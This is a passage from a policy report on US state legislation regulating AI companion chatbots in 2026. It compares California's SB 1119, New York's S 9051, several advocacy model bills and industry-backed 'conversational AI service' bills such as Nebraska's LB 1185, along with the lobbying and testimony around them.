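SB 1119, by Padilla, and AB 2023, by Assembly member Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, were parallel bills. The sponsors amended them to match, which gave the proposal a route through each chamber. SB 1119's authors named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

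SB 243 mainly requires operators to disclose, remind and refer. SB 1119 also regulates how the product works for children. By default, chatbots must limit how long a child can use them, send no notifications and restrict what they remember from earlier conversations, and only a parent can change these settings. Operators must assess the risks to children, submit to independent audits and send the findings to the attorney general. They can also be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, including self-harm content, sexual material and romantic role-play. SB 1119 restored, over TechNet's objections, the audits that legislators had cut from SB 243 a year earlier.

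The June draft in the committee analysis and the authors' account of the final bill, the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, show what changed in the last two months:

- **Parental alerts.** In June, operators had to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of a "covered harm". That term included financial loss, severe emotional harm, privacy intrusions and discrimination. The final duty applies to a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or when the operator knows that a child has harmed themselves.
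- **Private lawsuits.** The June text let a minor who suffered actual harm sue over any violation. Families can now sue over crisis referrals, parental notice, default settings and harmful outputs. Missing audits and risk assessments are not on that list.
- **Risk assessments.** The committee described them as annual, and business groups called that overly prescriptive. Operators must now carry them out before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot.
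- **Flattery.** The June draft banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, and business groups objected that the term was subjective. The authors' summary of the final bill refers to excessive praise or flattery.

A rule that covered every severe emotional harm could have sent parents many false alarms, and some teenagers would have stopped confiding in a chatbot that might report them. But with the narrower alert, a parent may hear nothing when a child becomes deeply dependent on a chatbot but shows no sign of self-harm.

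Advocates also won some changes. The June list of forbidden outputs did not mention romantic role-play. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted to forbid operators from programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children, and other groups made similar requests. The final bill covers romantic role-play and emotionally manipulative outputs that foster reliance and isolation, but it does not ban simulated friendship.

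In July, TechNet, the state Chamber of Commerce and other business groups still opposed the bill unless it was amended. OpenAI supported the final version and, as Lecher reported, said it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". The company also had its own reasons to support it. Parsons (2026), in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, explained that large companies spend money on safeguards and generally prefer every competitor to face the same requirements. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that audits and yearly assessments would cost its members disproportionately. OpenAI's support is poor evidence that the law is weak, because a rule that a large company can easily afford may keep smaller rivals out of the market.

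### New York's second law

New York also went further in 2026 with S 9051, which is partly based on AB 1064, the California bill Newsom vetoed. Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed S 9051 with Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (2026). California's committee staff described the New York bill as building on AB 1064's language. That summer two California groups, Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute, said they would support SB 1119 if legislators added elements of S 9051.

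The legislature passed the bill in the first week of June. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported a unanimous vote in the Assembly, where Alex Bores sponsored it. Hochul signed it on 28 October, less than a week before she was up for re-election.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) replaces AB 1064's test of what a chatbot is capable of with a list of twelve forbidden features. It bars operators from giving minors a chatbot that, for instance, presents itself as human, flatters the user or encourages secrecy. The list also includes unprompted questions about the user's emotions and the use of personal information from earlier sessions, almost the same behaviour that New York's 2025 law used to define an AI companion. A chatbot that fits the 2025 definition therefore cannot lawfully behave that way with minors from 1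 January 2027.

The 2026 law also covers more systems than the 2025 one. It applies to any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", and it exempts research and productivity tools only if they cannot respond on other topics. ChatGPT can discuss almost anything, so the 2026 law would cover it, though the 2025 law probably does not. Both laws remain in force, so a general assistant can face twelve kinds of restrictions with children without having to remind adults that it is a machine.

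Age checks are also stricter. The law defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. But an operator may offer the forbidden features to adults only after checking their age with an approved method, and a user's own claim to be an adult does not count. An operator that never checks has to remove the features for everyone. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that the age-check mandate contradicted the bill's knowledge standard, and that the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools.

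An early version let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50 (2026), but the enacted law, like the 2025 law, leaves enforcement to the attorney general. She can ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Complying could cost a chatbot company more than the fines.

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called the New York law the strongest of its kind in the country, while Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said several of its categories were broad or undefined. A tutoring bot that praises a child's essay might count as engaging in flattery, and the law does not define how much praise is too much. California relies more on assessments and audits, which gives operators more room to decide how to meet the standard but makes violations harder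 for outsiders to spot.

### Why first texts become templates

A sponsor who copies an enacted law starts with a text that lawyers have already checked and opponents have fought over, and can point out that a governor signed it. This helps most in states where the legislature has few staff and meets for only a few months.

Companies also have reasons to favour an existing text. An operator that has built a three-hour reminder for New York can switch it on in another state with little extra work, while a different interval would take more. The interval may be arbitrary, and New York's law doesn't explain it. The same interval appears in Vanel's bill, in SB 243's rule for minors and in Washington's rule for adults. New York and California were working on their bills at the same time, so either could have influenced the other.

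States that copy a law also copy its compromises. SB 243 doesn't require audits because California's legislators removed that requirement under industry pressure. A legislature that copies the law starts from this weaker version, even if its own members have never debated audits. Similarly, a state that adopts New York's narrow 2025 definition will probably exclude ChatGPT, whether or not its sponsors intend to.

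Sponsors also promote their laws as models for other states. Padilla predicted that Adam's Law would become "the national blueprint", and Wicks expected the rest of the country to follow it. Gluck told Levy that other states could follow either California's or New York's new approach when their legislatures reconvene in 2027.

So far, states have copied the New York and California laws without evidence that they work. TechNet pointed out in July 2026 that nobody had data showing whether California's SB 243 was working. The trade association had an interest in delay, but the dates support its point. Ten other states had enacted companion chatbot laws by September 2026, and California's operators do not have to start reporting until July 2027.

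## Model bills written by advocacy groups

Legislators who want stricter rules than the 2025 laws in New York and California can introduce a complete bill written by an advocacy group. Sponsors in seven states introduced one such bill, the People-First Chatbot Bill, in 2026, but none of them got it enacted.

Winters, Williams and Bouffard's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) came from three organisations: the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups; EPIC, a privacy research group; and Fairplay, which campaigns to protect children from technology companies. According to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026), they released it on 22 January and criticised "weak and unproductive" proposals elsewhere.

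Other groups focus on children. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Model State Law* covers chatbots' human-like features. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, proposed the SAFE CHAT Act in its *Model Legislation* (2025). The newest bill is the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its work on extreme risks from AI.

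| Model bill | Covers | Central duty | What a private plaintiff can claim without proving a loss in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First | All chatbots, users of every age | Ensure that the chatbot causes no injury | $5,000 per privacy violation; $5,000 in total for disclosure violations |
| Public Citizen | All chatbots, where minors use them | Keep human-like features from minors | $100 to $750 per user per incident |
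| SAFE CHAT (EPPC) | Companion chatbots only | Verify age and shut out minors | $10,000 per violation |
| Safe AI for Kids (Future of Life Institute) | Chatbots open to the public or likely to attract minors | Pass an independent safety test before release | At least $7,500 per violation |

### Liability without fault

The People-First bill defines a chatbot as any automated system that generates information in a way that simulates conversation. It has no exemption for customer service bots or productivity tools, so it covers an airline's support bot and ChatGPT as well as Replika. The bill is this broad because chatbots have allegedly harmed adults as well as children.

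The bill makes operators strictly liable for injuries their chatbots cause users, which means they have to pay even if they took all reasonable care. Strict liability already applies to physical goods, such as a charger that starts a fire, and the bill declares chatbots to be products so that the same law covers them. But the plaintiff in an ordinary product case has to prove that the product was defective. The bill's own liability clause doesn't mention defects, so a user would apparently need to prove only that the chatbot caused the injury, which would still be hard in a suicide case.

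Most of the other clauses concern data. Operators could not sell chat logs, use them to target advertisements or train models on minors' conversations, and they could train on adults' conversations only with their consent. Fairplay's theory is that chatbots build unhealthy attachments by profiling their users, so limits on profiling should weaken those attachments. The bill requires no crisis protocol, although all twelve states with companion chatbot laws require one. It leaves most safety measures to rules that the attorney general would write.

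In June 2026 Winters and colleagues revised the safety section. The January text required operators to assess unspecified "risks of harm" every month and mitigate them as the attorney general's rules required, for users of all ages. The June text lists the risks as emotional dependence, compulsive use and "covered harms", meaning death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that needs urgent treatment. Operators would also have to switch off any design feature that creates an unreasonable risk of these for a user they know, or should know, is under 18. The new text is clearer, but it removes the general duty to mitigate risks, which also covered adults. Adults keep the privacy rules and the right to sue over an injury.

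The attorney general, a district attorney or a municipality could enforce the whole bill. Individuals could sue over the privacy and disclosure sections, but not over a missing risk assessment. The bill states that any violation of those two sections is an "injury in fact", the concrete harm that courts often require before hearing a case. Federal courts do not treat such a declaration as conclusive, but state courts apply their own rules.

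### How the authors made the bill easy to adopt

According to its drafting notes, the People-First bill reuses language from enacted laws and pending bills where possible. Borrowed wording saves a legislature's lawyers some work. The bill's definition of a "dark pattern", an interface that undermines a user's choices, explicitly includes anything the Federal Trade Commission calls a dark pattern.

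Square brackets in the model bill mark the choices left to each state. A sponsor chooses whether operators need parental consent to process the data of children under 13 or of everyone under 18, names the agency that writes the rules, and fills in the state's standard for a wiretap warrant, which police would need to obtain chat logs.

The bill is also written to withstand lawsuits, since industry groups have challenged other technology laws in court. It therefore regulates data, notices and product design and does not forbid chatbots to discuss particular subjects. A severability clause keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. The notes list an email address for each author, and EPIC (2026) offers legislators a Word file of the text.

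Vermont's drafters drew on the model bill. The definition of "advertisement" in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the regulation of chatbots* (2026) differs from the model's by one comma. The Future of Life Institute based its own model bill on the same model bill. It has almost the same definition, the same ban on using chats to target advertisements and the same rule on the font size of notices, but replaces "chatbot provider" with "chatbot operator".

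### Seven introductions and no law

The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) lists the seven states but not the bill numbers. The table matches the states to bills partly by using Public Citizen's tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, last updated on 20 May 2026. The matches for Vermont, Kansas and Maryland are certain because EPIC or witnesses identified the bills. The matches for Arizona, Louisiana and South Carolina rest on the tracker's label "data privacy approach", which also appears on the Vermont, Kansas and Maryland bills. The Illinois match is a guess based on the label "product liability".

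| State | Bill | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | H 784 | Died in committee |
| Kansas | SB 499, HB 2772 | Failed |
| Maryland | HB 1250, SB 827 | Failed |
| South Carolina | HB 5138, SB 896 | Failed |
| Arizona | HB 2737 | Introduced, no chamber vote by 20 May |
| Louisiana | HB 791 | Introduced, no chamber vote by 20 May |
| Illinois | Probably HB 5044 | Introduced, no chamber vote by 20 May |

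None of the seven states had a companion chatbot law by September. In Vermont, 18 Democrats and two Republicans sponsored the bill, but it never left the House commerce committee, according to LegiScan's *VT H0784* (2026). Kansas legislators combined the People-First text with another EPIC model bill, on the design of online services for children, in SB 499, so both failed when the bill did.

The bill ran into trouble even though more than 70 organisations backed it at its launch, including nurses' and farmers' unions, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group. The coalition grew when two Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, introduced a federal version on 9 July, which Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, endorsed. Few of these groups have members with much influence in any one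 statehouse, whereas the companies that opposed the bill have employees and lobbyists in most states.

### The objections in Maryland

Maryland has the fullest record of the arguments. Delegate Lily Qi and six colleagues introduced HB 1250 on 12 February (Maryland General Assembly, *Consumer Protection and Product Liability*, 2026). They reworded the model bill and split the duties between developers and operators. Their definition covers generative AI systems that hold a conversation and adapt their responses to the user (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note*, 2026).

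The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists 14 witnesses in favour of the bill and 14 against it for the House hearing on 3 March, plus three who wanted amendments. The Maryland Bankers Association signed up twice, once against the bill and once in favour with amendments. The arguments below come from the committee's file of written testimony, which opens with Winters's *Testimony of the Consumer Federation of America* (2026).

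Several groups objected to the bill's breadth. Game publishers said it would make them interrupt players every hour to say that a fictional character is not human. Counties worried that it would cover their automated non-emergency phone lines, and banks and insurers asked for exemptions because other regulators already supervise them. The Motion Picture Association, like the advocacy groups, drafted from a template. It proposed replacing the bill's definition with one that combined the three conditions in New York's 2025 law with exemptions much like California's.

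Bouffard's testimony for Fairplay explains why the authors resisted a bill that covered only companion chatbots. He described Adam Raine, who started using ChatGPT for homework. The film studios' definition might well have excluded ChatGPT, as New York's probably does.

TechNet called strict liability for chatbots unprecedented. It argued in its letter that a general-purpose system, unlike a physical product, has no defined use, so its maker cannot foresee every conversation. Winters compared a chatbot to a dryer whose faulty heat sensor starts a fire, and said that victims should not have to argue in every case over whether a chatbot is a product. His comparison supports only part of the model bill, because a faulty sensor is a defect that the maker could have fixed, while the bill would make an operator pay even where nobody could point to a fault. The attorney general's office supported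 the bill "in concept" and welcomed the private lawsuits, because it had few resources of its own to enforce the bill.

Opponents said that monthly safety tests could not cover a system that can discuss unlimited topics and would create paperwork. In a partial concession to them, the June revision of the model bill dropped the monthly schedule and called for results to be published every quarter.

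The ban on targeted advertising was a bigger threat to free services. TechNet, the Maryland Tech Council, the state Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all predicted that users would have to pay, see irrelevant advertisements or lose access. Their letters are similar enough to suggest shared drafting, and none includes a figure for the revenue at stake. EPIC's letter gave the example of a teenager who tells a chatbot about disordered eating and then sees advertisements for weight-loss drugs.

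The same opponents complained that the bill's consent rules differed from those in Maryland's general privacy law, which had taken effect only in October 2025. EPIC replied that the bill would extend that law's protections to chatbots, but a business would still need two consent procedures.

**Professional advice.** Several letters warned that a chatbot could no longer explain a hospital bill or a lease, because Maryland's text prohibited "providing advice" that requires a licence. Maryland's drafters prompted this objection by rewording the model bill's clause, which only forbids an operator to imply that a chatbot's output comes from a licensed professional or is equivalent to such a professional's advice.

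The Entertainment Software Association argued that courts treat games as protected expression and do not impose strict liability for the ideas in books or films. EPIC answered that the bill restricts no content. That answer defends the privacy and disclosure clauses well, but it is weaker for the liability clause because the injuries in the best-known lawsuits allegedly came from what chatbots wrote.

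The bill does not require age verification, but an operator's duties change when it knows or reasonably believes that a user is a minor. Chamber of Progress, another technology association, predicted that cautious companies would therefore check everyone's age and collect more personal data. The bill bans nobody from using chatbots, as EPIC stressed, but an operator barred from training on minors' conversations still has to work out which users are minors.

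The Senate version had its own hearing on 12 March, and both bills failed. HB 952, a narrower Maryland bill on companion chatbots that the film studios preferred, also failed. EPIC had told the House committee that HB 952 needed major amendments, partly because it used four different terms for the company responsible and defined only one of them.

### Keeping features or whole products from minors

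Public Citizen's bill targets behaviour that makes a chatbot seem like a person. Minors could not use a chatbot that claims to have feelings, poses as a friend, partner or therapist, or nudges the user to come back for companionship. A 14-year-old could still use a homework helper without these features. Operators would need "reasonable age verification" before offering a chatbot with these features, and could offer everyone else a version without them.

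The attorney general could seek up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional. These sums, and the $100 to $750 for private plaintiffs, match those in California's 2018 consumer privacy act. They are small next to the $5,000 to $10,000 in the other model bills, but class actions could multiply them.

In a note to lawmakers, Public Citizen recommends that companies wind down existing use slowly while turning away new users, because children who depend on a chatbot may be at risk if they lose it overnight. The People-First bill has no such provision, though it would also change products that people are attached to.

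Public Citizen does not identify which sponsors used its text, but its tracker shows how bills taking a similar approach fared. By 20 May it had labelled about two dozen bills as protecting minors from "manipulative features", and only Washington's had become law. Public Citizen judged that six of the eight laws then on the list protected people only from "extreme harms". California's SB 1119 and New York's S 9051, also among the two dozen, became law in the autumn. Their sponsors worked from other texts, so their success is due more to the approach than to Public Citizen's wording.

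The SAFE CHAT Act goes further and would keep minors off companion chatbots entirely. *Summary of The SAFE CHAT Act* (Lawrence and Morell, 2025) limits the bill to products that have human-like features, include features that prolong use, and send unprompted messages, and it excludes ChatGPT and Grok. Operators would have to verify ages and then delete the identifying data. Account contracts signed by minors would be void. The summary also states that no state or federal bill had yet become law. New York had in fact enacted one in May, and Newsom had just signed SB 243.

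Lawrence and Morell expect companies to challenge age checks as a burden on adults' speech. They rely on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld age verification for pornography websites and held that adults have no right to avoid it. The analogy may not hold, because the Court's reasoning depended on the states' power to keep sexual material from minors, and no comparable rule covers conversations with a companion chatbot. The bill is meant to avoid this problem by regulating a chatbot's features, regardless of what it talks about.

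An earlier bill, Minnesota's SF 1857, introduced in 2025, would have barred companion platforms from letting minors use chatbots for recreation, with penalties of up to $5 million, according to the Transparency Coalition's *AI companion chatbots are ramping up risks for kids* (2025). Its sponsors folded it into another bill that failed in 2026. Public Citizen's tracker lists only one bill that would keep minors off chatbots altogether, Minnesota's HF 1991, which also failed.

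### Groups that work on other people's bills

Advocates also try to shape bills they did not write. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that tracks state AI legislation, sent Jai Jaisimha to testify for Washington's HB 2225, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*. The Nexus of Privacy's own witness backed the bill but wanted its limits on manipulation to protect adults too, which is the People-First position. KNKX (2026) reported in February that HB 2225 would require hourly reminders for users in general, but the version that became law kept the hourly interval only for minors. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) called the bill's definitions too vague to comply with.

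Advocacy groups can also add chatbots to a bill that already has supporters. The coalition behind the Kids Code, a model law on children's online safety, expanded its 2026 text to cover them, as Pluribus News' *Chatbot risks prompt expansion of Kids Code bills* reported. It expected online safety bills in at least half a dozen states.

### Testing before release

The Future of Life Institute's bill would require a chatbot to pass an independent evaluation before the public can use it. A state agency would write the standards, keep a list of at least five qualified evaluators and assign one to each operator. Operators would pay fees into a state fund, and the fund would pay the evaluators, who could not evaluate the same operator more than twice in a row. These rules are meant to stop operators from choosing lenient evaluators.

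The evaluators would test for harm to mental health, physical harm, misuse of data, designs unsuitable for children and financial exploitation. They would have to simulate minors in long conversations, including ones where the user tries to get around the safeguards. Peart and colleagues found that most models were weakest at noticing distress when conversations were long.

Passing the test would not protect an operator from lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute copies the People-First idea that a company is liable even if it took reasonable care, and adds that it is liable even if no safer design was available. It also rules out the defence that a chatbot acted autonomously. Fines start at $7,500 for a negligent violation and rise to at least $50,000 for one that harms a minor, with each affected child counted as a separate violation.

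The bill would not require operators to verify users' ages, such as by asking for identification. An operator would count as knowing that a user is a minor if the user gives a minor's age or mentions, for example, being in eighth grade.

A sponsor who copied the bill unchanged would copy several mistakes. The bill requires a new evaluation for any substantive change to the AI model, its safety filters or its data practices. That includes repairs to a dangerous filter, and the bill does not make clear whether a repair has to wait for the evaluation. The schedule is inconsistent because the agency gets 180 days to write the standards, but operators of existing chatbots have to submit to evaluation within three months. The enforcement section also refers to a private right of action in Section 10, but the bill ends at Section 9 and the right is in Section 8.

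The Future of Life Institute presents the bill as a way to protect children without banning AI, and Megan Garcia endorsed it. The bill came out on 24 July 2026, after most legislatures had adjourned, so few sponsors can introduce it before 2027.

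## The bill text that Google and other companies support

None of the People-First bills became law in 2026, but legislatures in six states passed closely related versions of a rival text on "conversational AI services". Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill. The bills in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska became law, though Hawaii's changed a great deal before it passed. Google publicly supported at least three of the six bills, and some child safety advocates suspect that technology lobbyists wrote them.

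### Nebraska's version

Senator Eliot Bostar's LB 1185 is a good example. The five-page bill has all three features that critics attack: an exemption for chatbots built into other services, no private right to sue, and a demanding test for when an operator knows that a user is a minor.

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026) applies to any AI program that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". This definition doesn't mention memory, friendship or emotional questions, so the company-backed text covers more products than New York's 2025 law, one of the first templates. For example, it covers ChatGPT, which the New York law probably doesn't.

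The definition excludes tools that companies market to developers or researchers, tools for commercial use by businesses, tools that a business uses internally, programs limited to a "narrow and discrete topic", voice assistants on consumer devices, and features inside another program that is not itself a conversational service.

The bill gives adults few protections. An operator must disclose that its chatbot is an AI only where a reasonable person would be misled. It must have a crisis protocol that refers users to a hotline or similar service, and it cannot "knowingly and intentionally" program the chatbot to present itself as a provider of professional mental health care. Unlike California's SB 243, the bill doesn't require operators to publish the protocol or report on it.

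Minors with accounts get more:

- a permanent notice that they are talking to an AI, or one at the start of each session and every three hours
- no points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals, if the operator intends them to increase use
- reasonable measures against sexually explicit images, statements urging sexual conduct and statements that sexually objectify the child
- reasonable measures against statements that would make a reasonable person think the chatbot is human
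- tools for managing privacy and account settings, which parents of children under 13 also get

California's legislators cut a ban on unpredictable rewards from SB 243, so its return in this bill is a small gain for advocates. The rule about seeming human is weaker than it looks, because the bill lists simulated emotional dependence and romantic innuendo only as examples of statements that make a chatbot seem human. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm only a program, but I need you" might therefore comply.

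The same phrases appear in Hawaii's SB 3001. The state attorney general's office advised legislators to delete these restrictions because it thought the undefined terms were too vague and the rules might infringe protected speech. Its advice is in the file of testimony for a Senate hearing on 10 February, which opens with the *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

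Only Nebraska's attorney general can enforce LB 1185. Penalties start at $1,000 per violation and are capped at $500,000 per operator. New York's penalty of $15,000 a day would exceed that cap in 34 days. Nebraska's attorney general can also recover actual damages for people harmed by a violation.

A further clause protects the developer of an AI model when another company's chatbot, built on that model, breaks the rules. Coltrane Kubo of Aidgentic, a small automation agency, opposed the Hawaii bill largely on the grounds that firms like his cannot repair flaws inside models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained. He compared the bill to blaming a website builder for a faulty browser. His argument is strong for harmful replies that originate in the model, but much weaker for notices, account settings and crisis referrals, which an operator can add itself.

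### Snapchat's My AI under the bill

In testimony for a Hawaii House hearing on 24 March, Mick Tobin, co-founder of the Young People's Alliance, used Snapchat's built-in chatbot, My AI, as an example (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026). He wrote that Snapchat pins My AI to the top of teenagers' chat lists, that teenagers cannot remove it, and that it remembers earlier conversations.

LB 1185 as introduced has a carve-out for embedded features that would exempt My AI. The chatbot is a feature of Snapchat, which is a social media app and not a conversational AI service. Under the act, Snap would not have to give its young users disclosures, a crisis protocol or protection from sexual content. All of those duties would apply if Snap offered the same chatbot as a separate app. Georgia's SB 540 has no such carve-out, so My AI would not be exempt on that ground.

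Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition told the same Hawaii committee that the carve-out would exempt Google's Gemini and Meta AI. His claim is too broad for Gemini. The bill would apply to the stand-alone Gemini app, because that app exists to hold conversations, but would exempt Gemini inside Google Docs.

**The knowledge standard.** LB 1185's rules for minors apply only if the operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of the user's age. Suppose legislators removed the carve-out and a 13-year-old who had registered as a 19-year-old told My AI about eighth-grade homework. Snap could argue that one remark made it suspicious but not certain. The bill ties the test to the circumstances, which gives an attorney general some room to argue from what the child wrote. Even so, a company is safer if it ignores such clues than if it studies them.

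The rules for minors also depend on having an account. A child who uses some other chatbot as a guest gets none of them.

**Private suits.** If My AI encouraged the same child to hide self-harm, the parents could not sue under LB 1185 and would have to persuade the attorney general to bring a case. They could still bring an ordinary product liability claim, as Adam Raine's parents did against OpenAI, because the act only declines to create a new right to sue. The Hawaii State Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001 S.D. 2* (2026), a Senate draft, went further. Nothing in it could "support a private right of action under any other law", so parents might not have been able to rely on a breach of the chatbot law in another claim.

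The exemption for embedded features is more distinctive of the company-backed text than enforcement by the attorney general alone, which is not a sign of company drafting. New York's 2025 law also lets only the attorney general enforce it, and no company is known to have written that law.

### Drafting, requested amendments and public support

*Six states, one playbook*, a March 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, first drew wide attention to the resemblance between the six bills. It described them as structurally similar to Oregon's SB 1546 but with carve-outs that Oregon's law lacks, and said the similar wording suggested some coordination. Google and the sponsors did not answer Transformer's questions about the carve-outs or Google's role. Bostar introduced LB 1185 in January, two months before Oregon's legislature passed its bill, so he cannot have copied the finished law.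 He may have worked from Oregon's pending bill or from a draft that both states shared.

Critics have alleged three kinds of involvement, and the evidence for each differs in strength.

**Drafting.** The strongest accusation is in the headline of NPR's September 2026 investigation, which describes Google as "drafting" chatbot laws around the country. NPR reported Google's involvement in at least ten states, compared with six in Transformer's article. Sean Camacho, the sponsor of Colorado's HB 1263, had already said openly that he worked with technology companies on the bill. At a Nebraska hearing, a committee member who had just received a letter from TechNet asked Bostar whether TechNet had brought him the bill. Bostar answered that it began with his own interest in the subject, and that he then worked with the industry to find the right statutory language, according to the transcript in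 the Nebraska Legislature's *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee* (2026). He did not say who wrote the first draft.

Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen any model bill. He said Google negotiates provision by provision and has been consistent about what it wants. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, replied that lobbyists routinely supply whole bills and then use proxy groups to make it look as if the bills have local support. It gave Transformer no document to prove that this happened here.

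Google's written requests for amendments in Hawaii are the best direct evidence of what the company wants. The Hawaii bill was stricter than Nebraska's when it was introduced, and in February Google asked for changes that would have made it much more similar to Nebraska's.

| Google's request in Hawaii, February 2026 | LB 1185 as introduced, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reminders every three hours, not every hour | Every three hours |
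| No coverage of guests without an account | Rules for minors apply only to account holders |
| No coverage of chatbots integrated into other services | Features inside other programs exempt |
| Delete a clause that Google read as a private right of action | No private right of action |
| One year to prepare after enactment | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |

The match shows that Nebraska's text suited Google before any committee had changed it, but it does not prove that Google wrote it, because other technology companies want much the same things.

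By late March, Hawaii's bill exempted embedded features. Tobin and others objected, and a House committee then deleted all the exemptions and added limits on manipulative design. Google's response is in the hearing file for 1 April, which opens with the *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). Google still called the bill "thoughtful and effective", but it asked legislators to restore the exemptions and to strike the list of outputs that operators had to prevent for minors, which included techniques meant to foster emotional dependency. Google gave no reason for either request.

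A conference committee rejected Google's argument and rewrote the bill to cover an "AI companion" instead of a conversational AI service, the Hawaii State Legislature (2026) reported in April. The committee also restored hourly reminders for known minors. The governor signed that version on 14 July, according to *Gov. Msg. No. 1350* (Green, 2026).

Google openly backed the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska. Its lobbyist in Nebraska, Tim Hruza, told the committee that he had talked with Bostar in person since LB 1185 was introduced. Nobody testified against the bill, and the committee received twelve letters in favour and one against. Mary Pipher, a clinical psychologist who had not planned to speak, also told senators that a chatbot cannot be a therapist and that she "heartily" supported the bill.

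Nebraska's committee approved the bill 8 to 0 with an amendment that made seven changes, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026). Four adjusted wording. Another added an exemption for customer service bots, which Tech Nebraska, the state's technology association, had asked for at the hearing. The amendment also widened the definition of an operator from companies that both develop and offer a chatbot to anyone who offers one, and it changed "shall" to "may" in the attorney general's duty to enforce the act. Because private citizens cannot sue, nobody can compel enforcement. Legislators later moved these provisions into LB 525, according to FastDemocracy's *LB 1185* (2026).

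### The companies' case and the critics' replies

Google argues that a law should set a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry. The company says Gemini already refers users who mention suicide to crisis services and has safeguards to keep it from claiming sentience or simulating relationships with users under 18. A law that demands roughly what Google already does would cost the company little, but it would also force careless competitors to catch up, so Google's self-interest is not in itself a reason to reject the bill.

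The company also defended the three-hour interval as consistent with New York and California, and warned that a patchwork of state laws would be unworkable. Consistency is a fair concern for the software, but it is no reason to think that three hours is better for children than one.

Business groups in Nebraska cared most about lawsuits. Emily Allen of Tech Nebraska and Jennifer Creager of the Greater Omaha Chamber both praised the bill for leaving enforcement to the attorney general, which they expected to keep legal risk predictable. Both also thought its prohibitions were concrete enough for companies to build into their products. Hawaii's attorney general's office had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same phrases on emotional dependence.

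The critics reply that an attorney general without staff cannot deter anyone. Hawaii's consumer protection office gave this argument some support when it asked for $450,000 to hire a technologist, an attorney and an investigator. It also wanted to delete the requirement that an operator act "knowingly or intentionally" to be liable for passing a chatbot off as a therapist, because Hawaii's general consumer law requires no proof of intent. LB 1185 sets a harder test, requiring the attorney general to prove both knowledge and intent.

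Jaisimha pointed out that California, Oregon and Washington all let users sue, and told Hawaii's legislators that the industry had been neutral on those provisions. But a coalition led by TechNet opposed California's SB 243 while the legislature was considering it, which is hard to reconcile with his claim of neutrality. Nebraska families still have less protection from the same product than families in those three states, where operators already face private suits.

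Google gave two examples of embedded features that it said a chatbot law should leave alone. Google Maps uses generative AI to suggest places to visit, and Gemini in Google Docs summarises long documents. Few people would want a suicide protocol in a document summary, but an exemption can cover Google Docs without covering My AI. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) would exempt an embedded feature only if it was not designed to simulate companionship or encourage emotional dependence and is not part of a social media platform. A company that opposes wording like this has to explain why its companion features deserve an exemption.

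Some advocates fear that passing a weak law ends the debate. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that legislators would "feel like they did their job". But advocates in Hawaii used the weaker bill as a vehicle for stronger rules, and California followed SB 243 with a much stricter law within a year. Hiner's worry is more plausible in states such as Idaho, where legislators have fewer staff and little time to reopen a subject.

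### Whether knowledge standards force age checks

Critics think the "reasonable certainty" knowledge standard lets operators ignore children, but Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress argues that even this test could push companies to verify ages or collect excessive data about how people behave. He told Transformer that nobody can verify that a user is a minor without invading privacy.

The association also warned Maryland's legislators that cautious operators would check everyone's age. Adults would then have to hand over identification or submit to a face scan, and each operator would hold sensitive records that thieves could target. The Chamber of Progress, the free-market R Street Institute and others similarly warned that a federal bill, the CHAT Act, would endanger families' data security (R Street Institute, *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill*). The Computer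 & Communications Industry Association made the same complaint about two other federal bills. CCIA (2026) wrote that the bills' "ambiguous knowledge standards" force companies to verify ages even though the sponsors did not intend to require it, and that age verification systems had already led to several devastating data breaches.

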